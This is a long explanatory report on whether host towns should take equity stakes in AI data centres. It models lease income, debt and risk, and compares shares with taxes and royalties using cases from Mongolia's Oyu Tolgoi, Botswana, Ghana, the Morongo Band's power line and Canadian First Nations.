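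The parish's share might not extend to the rest of the site either. The venture covers about 2 gigawatts, but in July 2026 Meta raised the budget from $10 billion to $50 billion for a 5-gigawatt campus (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*).

Meta reused the model in July 2026, when it announced a venture, 80% owned by BlackRock's funds, for a 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). It will cost about $14 billion, of which lenders will provide $12.5 billion. Meta again gets four-year leases and gives a guarantee, this time starting at about $13 billion.

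### A 300-megawatt campus in a town of 10,000

Few towns will host anything as large as Hyperion. On 20 May 2026, Applied Digital, a Texas company that builds and rents out data centres, announced a tenant for a campus of more typical size, 300 megawatts (Applied Digital, 2026). The tenant, an unnamed hyperscaler with a strong credit rating, will pay about $7.5 billion over 15 years, an average of $500 million a year. The lease is *take-or-pay*, so the tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the building. The 300 megawatts are for the computers alone, and the site will have about 430 megawatts of grid power.

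This rent is not unusual. In June, Applied Digital (2026) announced its third lease with the same tenant, for 210 megawatts and $5.2 billion over 15 years, at nearly the same rent per megawatt. *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November lease with rent about 20% higher per megawatt.

Applied Digital's announcement does not include the cost of the campus or its debt, so the example below takes those figures from the larger deals.

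| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average rent | $500 million a year | $7.5 billion over 15 years |
| Building cost | $4.2 billion | $14 million per megawatt, as in El Paso |
| Running costs | Paid by the tenant | Michigan leases |
| Debt | $3.78 billion | 90% of the cost, as at Hyperion |
| Payments to lenders | $404 million a year | 6.58% interest, as at Hyperion, with equal payments over 15 years |
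| **Cash left for owners** | **$96 million a year** | Rent minus payments to lenders |
| Owners' own money | $420 million | 10% of the cost |

The assumption about running costs comes from KBRA, a credit-rating agency that rated $14 billion of bonds for the Michigan campus. The tenant there pays all the operating expenses once the buildings are finished. KBRA also noted that the owners can repay the bonds without a lease renewal, so the example clears the debt in 15 years. The rent is 11.9% of the building cost, the same as the expected return on cost that MTS gives for Digital Realty's projects. The example leaves out income tax because the partners in a project company usually pay it themselves and a town would normally be exempt.

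A 5% stake would then pay $4.8 million a year, or $480 for each of the town's 10,000 residents. The stake would be $21 million at cost, but the developer is unlikely to sell at that price because it has already done the difficult work of finding land, power and a tenant. A buyer content with a 12% return would pay about $33 million for the same 15 years of income.

A town without spare cash would have to borrow the price. If it could borrow at 5% over 15 years, residents would be left with much less:

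| How the town gets its 5% | Price | Yearly loan payment | Left per resident each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free carried interest | None | None | $480 |
| Bought at cost | $21 million | $2.0 million | $280 |
| Bought at market value | $33 million | $3.2 million | $165 |

These are averages, and the early years could pay less. If the tenant uses all its options to renew, the extra years add $10.7 billion to the lease, for a total of $18.2 billion. If those extra years number 15, as in Applied Digital's June lease, the totals imply that rent rises about 2.4% a year, from roughly $420 million at the start to $590 million by year 15. With equal payments to lenders, a free stake would pay about $85 per resident in the first year and $900 in the last. Lenders could even this out by letting repayments grow with the rent. A town that borrowed to buy its stake might have to cover the early shortfall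 from taxes.

### If the tenant does not renew

The owners would pay off the building's debt in 15 years, by the end of the lease. If the tenant then renewed on the terms above, they would collect about $710 million a year. The town's 5% would be worth $36 million, or about $3,600 per resident, before the cost of replacing worn-out cooling and electrical equipment. If the tenant left, the income would stop, a risk that Applied Digital warns its investors about. The owners would also have to pay for insurance, security and property tax on the empty building until they found another tenant. Most of a long-term shareholder's potential gain therefore depends on whether the tenant renews in the 2040s.

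The majority owners can also make the end of the lease much more dangerous by repaying the debt more slowly, which raises dividends in the meantime:

| Debt repaid over | Cash for all owners each year | 5% stake | Per resident | Debt left when the lease ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | $96 million | $4.8 million | $480 | None |
| 20 years | $155 million | $7.7 million | $770 | $1.4 billion |

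If the tenant leaves after 15 years under the slower schedule, the owners must find $1.4 billion or lose the campus to the lenders. An investment fund that plans to sell its shares after seven years has good reason to prefer the larger dividend. A town that expects to live beside the building for 40 years does not, but with 5% of the votes it would probably be overruled.

Shorter leases let tenants leave sooner, when the owners still owe more. Moody's reports in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that data centre leases in the United States used to last 10 to 15 years, but AI tenants increasingly want shorter terms. If the example campus had a four-year lease and 20-year debt, the owners would still owe about $3.4 billion when the tenant first had the chance to leave. If the tenant left, a guarantee like Meta's would pay out, but mostly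 to the lenders. MTS reports that the guaranteed sum at Hyperion stays above the outstanding debt, so the owners might recover some of their money. Without such a guarantee, they could lose all of it. A town that had borrowed for 15 years to buy its stake would still have 11 years of payments to make.

### How long the chips last

Whether a tenant renews its lease depends mostly on chips. Moody's puts the useful life of the main technology in a data centre at four to six years, so a company renewing its lease is usually also deciding whether to spend billions on new equipment for the same building. The trade publication Capacity puts the life of the chips themselves at three to five years, and notes that the bonds behind Hyperion and El Paso will have to outlast several generations of them.

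Companies disagree too. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the period over which it writes off its servers to five and a half years. Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that the large technology companies were writing off chips too slowly and so overstating their profits. Defenders of the longer periods reply that chips no longer good enough to train new models can still do less demanding work, such as running models that are already trained.

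The owner of $10.5 billion of chips in a 300-megawatt campus loses $1.75 billion of value a year if they last six years, and twice that if they last three. The difference is more than three times the rent on the building. A town that owns part of the building is protected from this loss during the lease, since the tenant must pay rent regardless. It bears the risk at renewal, when a tenant whose chips have lost value faster than expected may put the next ones somewhere else.

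### Borrowing in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, lenders had become more cautious about AI. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) described strong demand in September for bonds from banks and industrial firms, but wariness towards bonds from AI-related companies. In early November, MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reported that AI borrowers had needed to offer higher interest rates all year to find enough buyers.

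The strain was worst for weaker companies. By the end of October, yields on some bonds and loans for AI infrastructure had reached double digits, according to *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle against default had risen to levels more common for junk-rated borrowers. Musk warned that hundreds of small cloud companies could fail. The trading firm Citadel Securities was not predicting a credit crunch, and big technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars that week. But the industry needs trillions more over the next few years.

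A project's borrowing cost depends largely on its tenant. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on Hyperion, explains that the bonds closely follow the tenant's credit rating when a financially strong company leases the building for the full life of the bonds and guarantees either the rent or the building's value. A community that takes shares in a project company therefore relies on the tenant's finances as much as on the building.

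The interest rate matters so much because debt is 90% of the cost. In the example, the rent and the building stay the same and only the rate changes:

| Interest rate | Cash for all owners each year | 5% stake | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.58% | $96 million | $4.8 million | $480 |
| 8% | $58 million | $2.9 million | $290 |
| 10% | $3 million | $0.15 million | $15 |

No lender would accept the terms in the last row, because one small shortfall in rent would cause a default, so the owners would have to contribute more. If they put up 20% of the cost and borrowed the rest at 10%, they would have $58 million a year to share, and the town's stake would cost $42 million upfront. The stake would pay $2.9 million a year, about 7% of its price, which is less than the 10% the lenders would earn for taking a smaller risk.

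## How does a share differ from a tax, a royalty or a fixed payment?

Shareholders in a project are paid last, after the tax collector, the lenders and usually anyone with a contract, and they keep whatever is left. On the 300-megawatt campus, a free 5% share, a 1% royalty on the rent and a property tax of 0.12% would each bring the town about $4.8 million in an average year. If the tenant failed, the royalty and the tax could still bring in about half of that, while the free share would pay nothing. A share bought with a loan could cost the town $9 million a year. Mining countries have held shares like these for decades. Mongolia got 34% of a huge copper mine under a 2009 agreement and has not yet received a dividend.

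### Six claims on one building

The project company collects rent, *R*. Its running costs, *C*, come out of that, including any fees it pays its managers, and so do the interest and repayments it owes lenders, *D*. The remainder, *P*, is the owners' cash:

*P* = *R* − *C* − *D*

Each kind of claim takes its slice from a different figure.

| Claim | What the community receives in a year | Symbols |
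|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | *F* | *F* is the sum in the contract |
| Property tax | *t* × *V* | *t* is the tax rate, *V* the assessed value of the property |
| Royalty | *r* × *R* | *r* is the royalty rate |
| Profit share | *q* × *P*, or zero if *P* is negative | *q* is the percentage in the contract |
| Free carried interest | *s* × *k* × *P*, or zero if *P* is negative | *s* is the community's fraction of the shares, *k* the fraction of the cash that the directors pay out |
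| Share bought with a loan | The same, minus *L* | *L* is the yearly loan payment |

The loan payment is *L* = *B* × *i* ÷ (1 − (1 + *i*)⁻ⁿ), where *B* is the sum borrowed, *i* the interest rate and *n* the number of years.

A profit-sharing contract and a free share look much the same, except that the contract obliges the company to pay even when its directors decide to keep the cash, while a shareholder has to wait.

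The order of payment matters once the rent no longer covers everything. In most American states, unpaid property tax is a charge on the property that ranks ahead of the mortgage, so whoever ends up with the building has to settle it. The mortgage lenders come next. Contractual fixed payments normally rank behind them, with the company's other unsecured debts, and so do profit shares the company owes but has not paid. Loans from the company's own shareholders often come after that, and dividends come last.

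A royalty is harder to rank among the claims on a company. In an ordinary year the company pays it out of the rent, before the lenders get anything. After a bankruptcy, an unpaid royalty is usually an unsecured debt, unless a law imposes it or the parties have recorded it against the land so that it binds the next owner. Similarly, a town or county that accepts contractual payments in lieu of taxes, like those in Warrenton and Doña Ana County, may have a lower-priority claim in bankruptcy than it would have had with a tax.

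The town's own loan is outside this queue, because the bank lent to the town and expects *L* every year, whatever happens to the campus.

### The same $4.8 million, paid six ways

Each year, the example campus earns $500 million in rent and owes its lenders $404 million. In this example, a given year has an 80% chance of looking like that and a 10% chance of being a good year, with rent 20% higher, as in Applied Digital's November lease. In the remaining 10% of cases, the tenant has gone bankrupt, the lenders have taken over the building and a new tenant pays half the old rent. These odds are invented, but they keep the average value of a free 5% share close to the $4.8 million a year calculated earlier. The table sets every other claim to the same average.

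| Claim | Terms | Good year | Middling year | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment, guaranteed by a bank | $4.8 million a year | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Fixed payment, no guarantee | $5.4 million a year | $5.4 million | $5.4 million | Nothing |
| Property tax | 0.12% of value | $5.1 million | $5.1 million | $2.5 million |
| Royalty that binds the next owner | 1% of rent | $6.0 million | $5.0 million | $2.5 million |
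| Profit share or free carried interest | 5% | $9.8 million | $4.8 million | Nothing |
| Share bought with a loan | 14.7% of the shares for $97 million | $19.5 million | $4.8 million | A loss of $9.3 million |

With 10,000 residents, each $1 million is worth $100 per person.

Payouts on shares swing so widely because of the debt. A 20% rise in rent increases the owners' cash from $96 million to $196 million, and a 19% fall wipes it out. The property tax doesn't rise in the good year because the table assumes the assessor values the building at cost. Where assessors use rental income instead, the tax would behave much like the royalty.

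The last row uses the market price from the earlier example and a 15-year loan at 5%. The town has to buy almost three times as many shares to get the same average income, because most of the dividends go to the bank. In the bankrupt case, it owes about $930 per resident each year for worthless shares. If the developer sold at cost, the town would need only 8.6% of the shares and would lose $3.5 million a year.

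The tax rate in the table is far below what a property owner would ordinarily pay. A 1% tax on the building would raise $42 million a year, so a town that waived it in exchange for free shares would need about 41% of the company to break even. A 1% tax on $10.5 billion of new chips would raise another $105 million in their first year, which is more than the building's owners combined earn in a year. Waiving these taxes is therefore a very expensive way for a town to get a small stake.

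### Can a town carry the risk?

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government can often ignore the risk of a public investment and consider only its average return. If *n* people share a project whose yearly payout has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it varies), the total cost of the risk is roughly *a* × σ² ÷ 2*n*, where *a* measures how much each person dislikes risk. As *n* grows, this cost shrinks towards zero.

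A national treasury can therefore spread the risk much more thinly than a town can. The yearly payout from the loan-financed stake has a standard deviation of about $6.4 million, or $640 for each of the town's residents. If every American shared the stake, the standard deviation would be about two cents each. Even so, the formula puts the cost of the risk at only about $10 a year for a town resident who earns $40,000 and dislikes risk about as much as economists usually assume, against an average gain of $480.

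The real cost is higher because the loss falls directly on the town's budget, which usually has to balance, rather than on residents. For a town that spends $2,000 per resident, a loss of $930 per resident is nearly half the budget.

Arrow and Lind also assumed that the payout is unrelated to people's other income, which is false for a host community. If the town also collects a 1% tax on the building and the building loses half its value, the town loses $21 million a year in tax just as its shares stop paying, and some residents lose their jobs. An investor would advise the town to own small stakes in many campuses elsewhere, but the town can bargain for a stake only in the campus that needs its land.

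These risks matter more when a community buys shares than when it gets them for free, because it can't lose money on free shares. Governments can also take on part of the risk, as Canada does by guaranteeing loans to Indigenous nations that buy into energy projects.

### Who decides what counts as profit

The value of a claim on profit depends on how the company calculates profit. *What Do Communities Actually Get From a Data Center?*, a post on the public-finance blog polimetrics, warns that a company can legally shrink the reported profit of a single site through loans between related companies, depreciation schedules and the prices its subsidiaries charge each other. The post recommends a share of revenue instead, which is harder to hide and easier to audit.

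The majority owner of the example campus could do this with two changes. It could hire its own subsidiary as manager for 5% of the rent, or $25 million a year. It could also put in its $420 million as a 15-year loan at 12% instead of as share capital, and collect $62 million a year in loan payments. The tenant would pay the same rent, but the cash left for shareholders would fall from $96 million to $9 million a year, and the town's 5% would drop from $480 per resident to $47. A 1% royalty would still pay $5 million.

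A royalty on rent can yield little when the landlord and the tenant belong to the same group, because the group can set the rent as low as it likes. A hyperscaler that owns its building may charge itself no rent. In either case, the contract would need to base the royalty on something physical, such as the megawatts installed or the electricity used.

The usual argument for shares is that an owner sees more of a company's dealings than a tax collector does. Tax auditors study the company's figures years later, while a director can question a contract with the parent company before the board approves it. A community gets this advantage only if it has a director on the board. A 5% shareholder often has no director and would have to negotiate for the right to inspect the accounts and block such contracts.

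A share also brings in the most money in a boom. If the tenant renews after the owners have paid off the building, the town's 5% would bring in about $36 million a year, compared with $7 million from a 1% royalty. A national government could raise its taxes if it missed out on a boom, but a town that has signed a 20-year abatement generally can't.

The boom argument is weaker for AI than for mining. A mine's owner sells the copper and gains as soon as the price rises, but the campus owners have fixed their rent for 15 years. If AI profits rise sharply in that time, the tenant and the AI developers will keep the gain.

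### Mongolia's 34% of Oyu Tolgoi

Oyu Tolgoi is a copper and gold mine in the Gobi desert. The 2009 agreement gave Mongolia's government 34% of the mine's operating company, held through a state-owned firm, Erdenes. The other 66% belonged to a Canadian company, later called Turquoise Hill Resources, and now belongs to the mining group Rio Tinto. Under the original terms, the state could nominate three of the nine directors, according to News.mn.

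Mongolia did not have the money to pay for its part of the construction, so its partner lent it. The original interest rate was 9.9%, adjusted for American inflation. By 2021 it was 6.5 points above LIBOR, then the standard rate at which banks lent to each other. Turquoise Hill Resources' *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for 2021 describes two separate debts:

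- **Mongolia's debt for its shares.** The partner had put in $1.4 billion on Mongolia's behalf, and interest had added $1.0 billion. Mongolia was to repay this from its dividends.
- **The mine's debt to its majority owner.** The partner had also lent the mine itself money for construction. The balance was $8.1 billion, of which $2.2 billion was interest, and the mine had to repay all of it before paying any dividend.

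The second debt did more damage because the mine could not pay dividends until it had repaid Turquoise Hill. Mongolia had the right to repay its own loan in cash at any time, but the plan was to use its dividends, and interest accumulated on both debts while it waited. Turquoise Hill, whose main business was this mine, earned $993 million before tax in 2021, but Mongolia received no dividend.

Delays lengthened the wait for dividends. Work on the underground mine, where the richest ore lies, stopped in August 2013 during a dispute with the government and did not restart until May 2016. In 2019 the partners announced further delays and cost overruns. bne IntelliNews' *Mongolia demands Rio Tinto change “unfair” terms of deal* (2026) reports that the expected date of the first dividend slipped from 2017 to about 2037. EU Reporter says it slipped from 2019 to 2041 and puts the project's total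 debt at $20 billion by 2025.

Mongolia's board seats gave it information, but only after the money had been spent. In December 2020 the board set up a committee, with two members from Erdenes and two from Turquoise Hill, to find out why the underground mine was late and over budget. The committee hired independent consultants, whose 2021 report soon appeared in shareholder lawsuits against Turquoise Hill. The manager, a Rio Tinto subsidiary, had not guaranteed the cost or the completion date and was liable only for "gross fault".

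The state owned a third of the mining company but still argued with it about its profits. The tax office billed the company about $155 million for 2013 to 2015 and $228 million for 2016 to 2018, mostly over disputed deductions, and the company took the matter to international arbitration. In February 2026 the tax office demanded another $443 million for 2021 and 2022, which the company paid while reserving the right to contest it.

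The dispute over the share debt ended in January 2022, when Turquoise Hill wrote off all $2.4 billion. Mongolia's parliament had just passed a resolution listing what it wanted, and the company wanted the board to approve the next stage of the underground mine, which the board did unanimously. The state had leverage as a shareholder, but it also wrote the laws and approved the reserves. A town with 5% of a data centre would have much less power, both as a shareholder and as a government.

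The write-off removed *L* from the formulas above and turned a purchased share into a free one. It did not produce a dividend, because the mine still had to repay the $8.1 billion it owed its majority owner first. Oyu Tolgoi's *Year in review 2025* describes the same order, with operating cash repaying loans before any of it becomes dividends.

By March 2026 the interest rate on the loans was above 11%, according to bne IntelliNews, and Mongolia was demanding less than 6%. It got part of what it wanted, in stages. In May, Rio Tinto agreed to halve its management fees and drop duplicate charges. *Oyu Tolgoi Management Fees Halved as Mongolia Eyes Loan Restructuring* (Adiya, 2026) puts the saving at $2.2 billion over the mine's life and Mongolia's gain at $1.5 billion. That is far more than its 34% share of the saving, presumably because lower costs also raise the profit that Mongolia taxes.

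In June the two sides cut the loan rate from 10.5% to 7.9%, according to the Mongolian news report *Монгол Улс "Оюу толгой" төслөөс ашиг хүртэх боломж нээгдлээ* (Shuud.mn, 2026). Even on the 2021 balance, that saves the mine about $210 million a year in interest. The report puts the total value of the fee and interest cuts at $8.4 billion, of which Mongolia would gain about $4 billion. It also says the parties had agreed in principle to begin dividends in 2026.

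By September the date for dividends had moved again. Sonin.mn's *Оюу толгойн төслийн зардлыг бууруулж, ирэх онд ногдол ашиг авах асуудлаар тохиролцжээ* (2026) reports that the two sides signed the changes into their shareholders' agreement and that Rio Tinto's chief executive, Simon Trott, promised to work towards paying them in 2027.

On 11 November the government discussed a letter from the companies about its plan to collect 3 trillion tugrik in 2027, which is about $850 million, or $240 for each of Mongolia's 3.5 million people. The companies wrote that this would come on top of taxes and royalties and that they are drawing up a plan for it, according to the public broadcaster МҮОНРТ's *Оюу Толгой” ХХК 2027 оноос ногдол ашиг олгоно гэдгээ захидлаар мэдэгдлээ* (2026). Because the letter refers to dividends in proportion to shareholdings, the mine would have to distribute a total of about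 $2.5 billion. Two days later the finance minister said in an interview, published as Unen.mn's *З.Мэндсайхан* (2026), that officials still had to settle how and when the money would arrive.

Taxes and fees have so far brought in much more than dividends. Rio Tinto says the mine has paid $6.1 billion in taxes, fees and other payments since 2010, a period in which it paid no dividends. The Mongolian Mining Journal reported that Rio Tinto also told the government Mongolia's total return over the life of the mine would exceed the 53% minimum the constitution requires. That may well prove true, but a forecast for the whole life of a mine is little help to a government that needs the money now.

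The company has a reasonable defence. Armando Torres, one of the mine's executives, told GoGo Mongolia that the government chose to borrow for its share and repay from dividends. Mongolia put no cash into the shares, and its partner expected repayment from dividends, so Mongolia would probably have lost little on the loan if the mine had failed. The town in the example borrowed from a bank, so it has no such protection.

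Even a whole country can be too small to ignore the risk, contrary to Arrow and Lind's argument. The company says the mine accounts for more than 10% of Mongolia's economy, counting its indirect effects (S&P Global, June 2026). A collapse in copper prices would hit wages, taxes and dividends together.

### Ghana's free 10% and Botswana's half

Ghana's government doesn't have to borrow to buy shares in large mining companies, because by law it receives 10% of each one free. It also collects a royalty, which stood at 5% of revenue for many years. The royalty brings in money much more easily. A mine with $1 billion in revenue owes $50 million at that rate even if it makes a loss. For the 10% share to bring in as much, the company would have to distribute $500 million to its shareholders, which is half its revenue.

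Ghana has earned far more from mining royalties and company tax than from dividends. A few mines have paid dividends fairly regularly, but others have gone years without paying one while they repaid loans to their parent companies. Ghana's agreement with the American company Newmont partly avoids this problem. When gold is above a set price, Newmont pays 0.6% of revenue as an advance on the government's share of profits, which in effect turns part of that share back into a royalty.

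Botswana has the best record. Its government owns half of the diamond company Debswana, and De Beers owns the other half. The government started with 15% in 1969 and negotiated an increase to 50% in the mid-1970s, after the first mine proved far richer than expected. Together with tax and royalties, the shares have given Botswana roughly four-fifths of the mines' profits, and diamonds have typically supplied about a third of government revenue.

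Botswana had advantages that few hosts can match. The mines were profitable enough to pay for themselves quickly, and the government has as many seats on the board as De Beers. De Beers buys most of Debswana's diamonds and could gain by paying too little, so in 2012 the government set up its own company to sell part of the output independently, which gave it a way to check prices. Under a deal signed in 2025, that company gets 30% of the output for the first five years and 40% for the next five.

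Collecting dividends, royalties and taxes did not protect Botswana when people bought fewer natural diamonds, partly because laboratory-grown stones had become so cheap. Debswana's sales fell by about half in 2024, its output dropped from about 25 million carats to 18 million, and the economy shrank by about 3%. All three sources of revenue fell at once, as they would for a town whose only data centre lost its tenant. In 2025 the government nevertheless sought control of De Beers, which would tie even more public money to the price of diamonds.

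## What have Indigenous owners of power lines and power plants gained?

Indigenous owners of power lines have gained a steady and fairly modest income. Owners of power plants, gas wells and coal mines have had much more varied results, from billions of dollars to large clean-up liabilities. In the best-documented case, the Morongo Band's share of a Californian power line probably earns it about $7 million a year, roughly the same as the rent it collects for the land. Nearly all the tribe's influence over the line came from its control of the land, which it had before it owned a share of the line.

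### How an expired contract became a stake

The Morongo Band had good reason to distrust Southern California Edison. *Beyond the Wires* (Kurland, Pavia and Ferguson, 2025) traces their dispute to 1945, when Edison built a line across the reservation to bring power from the Hoover Dam to Los Angeles. Federal officials, acting as the tribe's trustee, put the damage to its land at about $25 an acre, although others had paid at least $100 an acre to cross the same reservation. Edison paid a lump sum of $6,421.50 and annual rent of $5 per mile. The line supplied no electricity to tribal members' homes.

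Edison's *right-of-way*, its legal permission to run the line across the reservation, ended after 50 years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines, could not renew it because the line was no longer needed to serve the dam. A Californian utility can force a power line onto private land but not onto tribal land, so the tribe could have asked a court to order the line off the reservation. Instead, it gave Edison another ten years, until 2005, and the two sides then argued over new terms until 2011.

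By that time Edison needed a bigger line because developers were building solar farms in the desert. The upgrade would raise the corridor's capacity from 1,600 to 4,800 megawatts. A route around the reservation would have cost $500 million to $1 billion more, taken seven more years, and crossed wilderness or possibly Joshua Tree National Park.

Edison kept offering money, and a retired employee recalled offers "far, far above fair market value". The tribe maintained that it wanted only fair compensation. It could wait because it owned one of the larger tribal casinos in the country. Maurice Lyons, a former chairman, told Edison's liaison officer that driving under the lines made his blood boil.

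Tom Tureen, a lawyer and investment banker who had long worked with the tribe, told ICT, an Indigenous news outlet, that he asked people he knew at Edison, "why don't you let the tribe invest in this upgrade?" Edison calculated that sharing the line's income would cost much less than a detour, and agreed.

Kurland and colleagues wrote their study for the Environmental Defense Fund and the Clean Air Task Force, two environmental groups that want more power lines built. Most of the people they interviewed had helped make the deal, so the study's history of the negotiations is favorable to both sides. The money can be checked separately in regulatory filings.

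### What the tribe earns

The two sides signed a pair of contracts on 27 November 2012. Under one, Edison pays rent for a 50-year right-of-way, starting at $6.5 million a year and rising by $500,000 every five years. If the increases run from the signing date, the rent is now $7.5 million. Edison owes the rent regardless of how much the line earns.

The other contract created the stake by giving a new company, Morongo Transmission, the option to pay up to $400 million, or half the cost of the line, for a 30-year lease on part of the line's capacity. The tribe owns 51% of Morongo Transmission. A company that Tureen set up to raise the money owns the other 49%. The investment firm Oaktree first backed that company, and the infrastructure investor Axium later took it over. Since Morongo Transmission leased half the capacity, the tribe's effective share is 25.5%.

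Edison still owns the power line's towers and wires, although people often say that the tribe owns the line. Morongo Transmission holds a long lease that entitles it to a share of the income.

Users of California's high-voltage grid pay into a common fund, which the grid operator, CAISO, divides among the lines' owners. According to CAISO's *June 01, 2026 TAC Rates* (2026), Morongo Transmission is due $50.3 million this year, before an adjustment of $5.3 million that balances earlier accounts. Southern California Edison (2025) charges the company $12.1 million for running its part of the line. Most of the rest repays the investment and provides a return on it. Morongo Transmission's *Transmission Owner Tariff* (2020) fixes this amount at $38.1 million a year for all 30 years.

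The company borrowed all the money it invested. The table assumes that the loan was $400 million, as ICT reports, and that the interest rate was 4.14%, as in a worked example attached to the 2012 contract.

| Morongo Transmission in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income from grid users | $50.3 million |
| Paid to Edison for running the line | $12.1 million |
| The company's own administration | $0.2 million |
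| Left to cover the investment | $38.1 million |
| Loan payments over 30 years (estimate) | $23.5 million |
| Left for the owners (estimate) | $14.5 million |
| **The tribe's 51% (estimate)** | **$7.4 million** |

The tribe would get about $8.3 million at an interest rate of 3.5%, and about $6.1 million at 5%. About 900 members lived on the reservation when Edison applied to build the line, so $7.4 million is around $8,000 for each of them. The tribe's share from July 2021, when the line opened, to the end of 2026 would come to about $40 million after loan payments.

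A company that invested none of its own money can make this profit because of how regulators set prices. FERC let Morongo Transmission charge as if its owners had paid for half of the investment themselves and were entitled to a 9.8% return on that half. The company pays interest of perhaps 4% on the whole sum and keeps the difference. Its contract caps the charge at what Edison could have collected, so customers pay no more than if Edison had kept the whole line. The tribe's gain comes out of profit that would otherwise have gone to Edison's shareholders, and in return Edison avoided the detour. As ICT explains, the right to invest in a regulated line is valuable in itself.

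Compared with the right-of-way, the stake was a lot of work for a similar income. The rent began with a signature, while the lease needed nine years of approvals:

- **September 2013.** FERC approved the lease itself, after several cities worried that it would raise bills.
- **August 2014.** FERC approved the method for setting the company's charges. A group of public utilities objected that customers would pay off in 30 years a line built to last 57.
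- **August 2016.** California's utility regulator approved construction, which began in 2018 and finished in May 2021, five months early.
- **March 2021.** FERC refused to wave through the final charges and ordered a hearing. Los Angeles's city utility feared higher costs for its customers.
- **June 2021.** The parties settled on a 9.8% return instead of the 10.3% the company had asked for, which cost the owners roughly $1 million a year at first.

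Kurland and colleagues date the final approval to September 2021, but *Landmark FERC Decision Paves Way for Clean Energy Tribal-Private Partnerships* (2022), by the company's law firm, Jenner & Block, dates it to January 2022. Members of Congress wrote to FERC more than once to speed up the approval. The lawyers included a former FERC commissioner, and a tribe without lawyers of that standing might well have run out of time or money.

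The objection about the 30-year period has some merit. The formula spreads 57 years of charges over 30, so customers pay the same total after accounting for interest, but today's customers pay more and those after 2051 pay less. The lease also ends in 2051, leaving the tribe with no stake to sell.

### Who controls the line

Under the 2012 contract, which Morongo Transmission (2020) attached to its application to join the grid, Edison "shall make all final decisions" on the project's design, permits and construction. Edison also maintains the line, and CAISO decides how much power flows along it. Morongo Transmission could inspect the budget, plans and accounts, and it was entitled to meet Edison at least every quarter until the line opened. It gave up the right to ask FERC for a higher fixed charge later.

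Edison did make some concessions that mattered to people living on the reservation. It moved the route away from the most heavily populated parts and submitted the design of the reservation's towers for the tribe's approval. The tribe won these concessions because it could refuse the right-of-way, on which its members vote. It would have had the same leverage if it had taken only rent. The right-of-way will expire before the line wears out, which will give the tribe another chance to bargain.

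The tribe's neighbours had no such power. In the nearby city of Beaumont, residents complained that some of the new towers would be about 40 feet taller than the old ones, on a hillside visible from the town. One wrote that the centre of a tower would be 50 feet from the edge of the right-of-way, on a steep slope very close to home. Residents were angry that Edison had considered this route infeasible until it reached its agreement with the tribe.

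Kurland and colleagues think the complaint has some merit, because Edison could not have used the route without the deal. Beaumont's residents had little chance to take part in the early talks and got no share of the income. Giving one affected community a stake can make possible a project that burdens a neighbouring community, as the Lubicon Lake Band's objection to the Woodland Cree data centre also suggests.

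### The charity that had the idea first

Tureen copied the structure from Citizens Energy, a non-profit company in Massachusetts that had made a similar agreement over the Sunrise Powerlink, a line near San Diego. Citizens Energy borrows money to cover the cost of part of a power line, leases some of the line's capacity, collects the regulated charge and gives away part of the profit.

FERC's *Order on Petition for Declaratory Order* (2021) covers Citizens Energy's third such deal, for an 18-mile line called the S-Line owned by the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in southern California. Citizens planned to invest up to $40 million for a 40-year lease, a big commitment for a group with net assets of $70 million. It needed FERC to approve an assumed half-and-half split between debt and owners' money before anyone would lend. Citizens promised half of its after-tax profit, about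 $500,000 a year, to the district's low-income customers.

According to CAISO's figures, the S-Line is due to bring in $5.1 million for Citizens Energy in 2026, so about 10 cents of each dollar would reach poor households. At Morongo, about 15 cents of each dollar goes to the tribe and nearly as much to its financial partner. In both cases, most of the rest goes to lenders and to running the line.

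The households that benefit from the S-Line hold no shares and have no vote. They qualify by income, wherever they live in the district, so a family beside the towers may get nothing. But they bear no risk and need no lawyers. If a community mainly wants help with its bills, having a charity hold the stake on its behalf is much simpler than owning the stake itself.

### Canada's half shares

Canadian utilities now offer stakes as a matter of policy. In 2022 Hydro One, Ontario's main transmission company, began offering First Nations half the equity in every new large line worth more than C$100 million. (The remaining amounts in this part are in Canadian dollars.) One early example is the 49-kilometre line from Chatham to Lakeshore, which serves greenhouses and factories in south-western Ontario. It opened at the end of 2024, about a year ahead of schedule.

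Hydro One had sold smaller stakes before. In 2014 the Saugeen Ojibway Nation paid about $72 million for roughly a third of the company that owns the Bruce to Milton line, which carries electricity from a nuclear power station. Under the newer policy, a First Nation no longer has to threaten to block a line to win each stake, but it still has to raise the money.

For the Indigenous owners of the Wataynikaneyap Power project in north-western Ontario, by contrast, the main gain is reliable electricity, and dividends come second. Twenty-four First Nations own 51% of the project, and private investors led by the utility company Fortis own the rest. The line runs for about 1,800 kilometres and connects remote communities that used to depend on diesel generators. Some of them had run out of generating capacity and could not connect new houses. The project depended on a federal commitment of about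 $1.6 billion because the line has too few customers to pay for it.

The largest recent purchase was a stake in a gas pipeline. In 2025 an alliance of 38 First Nations in British Columbia paid about $715 million for 12.5% of Enbridge's Westcoast system, which carries gas from the north-east of the province to the American border. It was the first deal to use a federal *loan guarantee*, the government's promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. The guarantee covered $400 million. Enbridge still runs the pipeline.

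Canada's federal government launched the guarantees in 2024 with a limit of $5 billion and doubled the limit the next year. Alberta and Ontario have similar schemes. The US Department of Energy has had the legal power to guarantee tribal energy loans since 2005 but did not offer its first guarantee until 2024, for a solar and battery project on the Viejas Band's reservation in California.

### What a guarantee is worth

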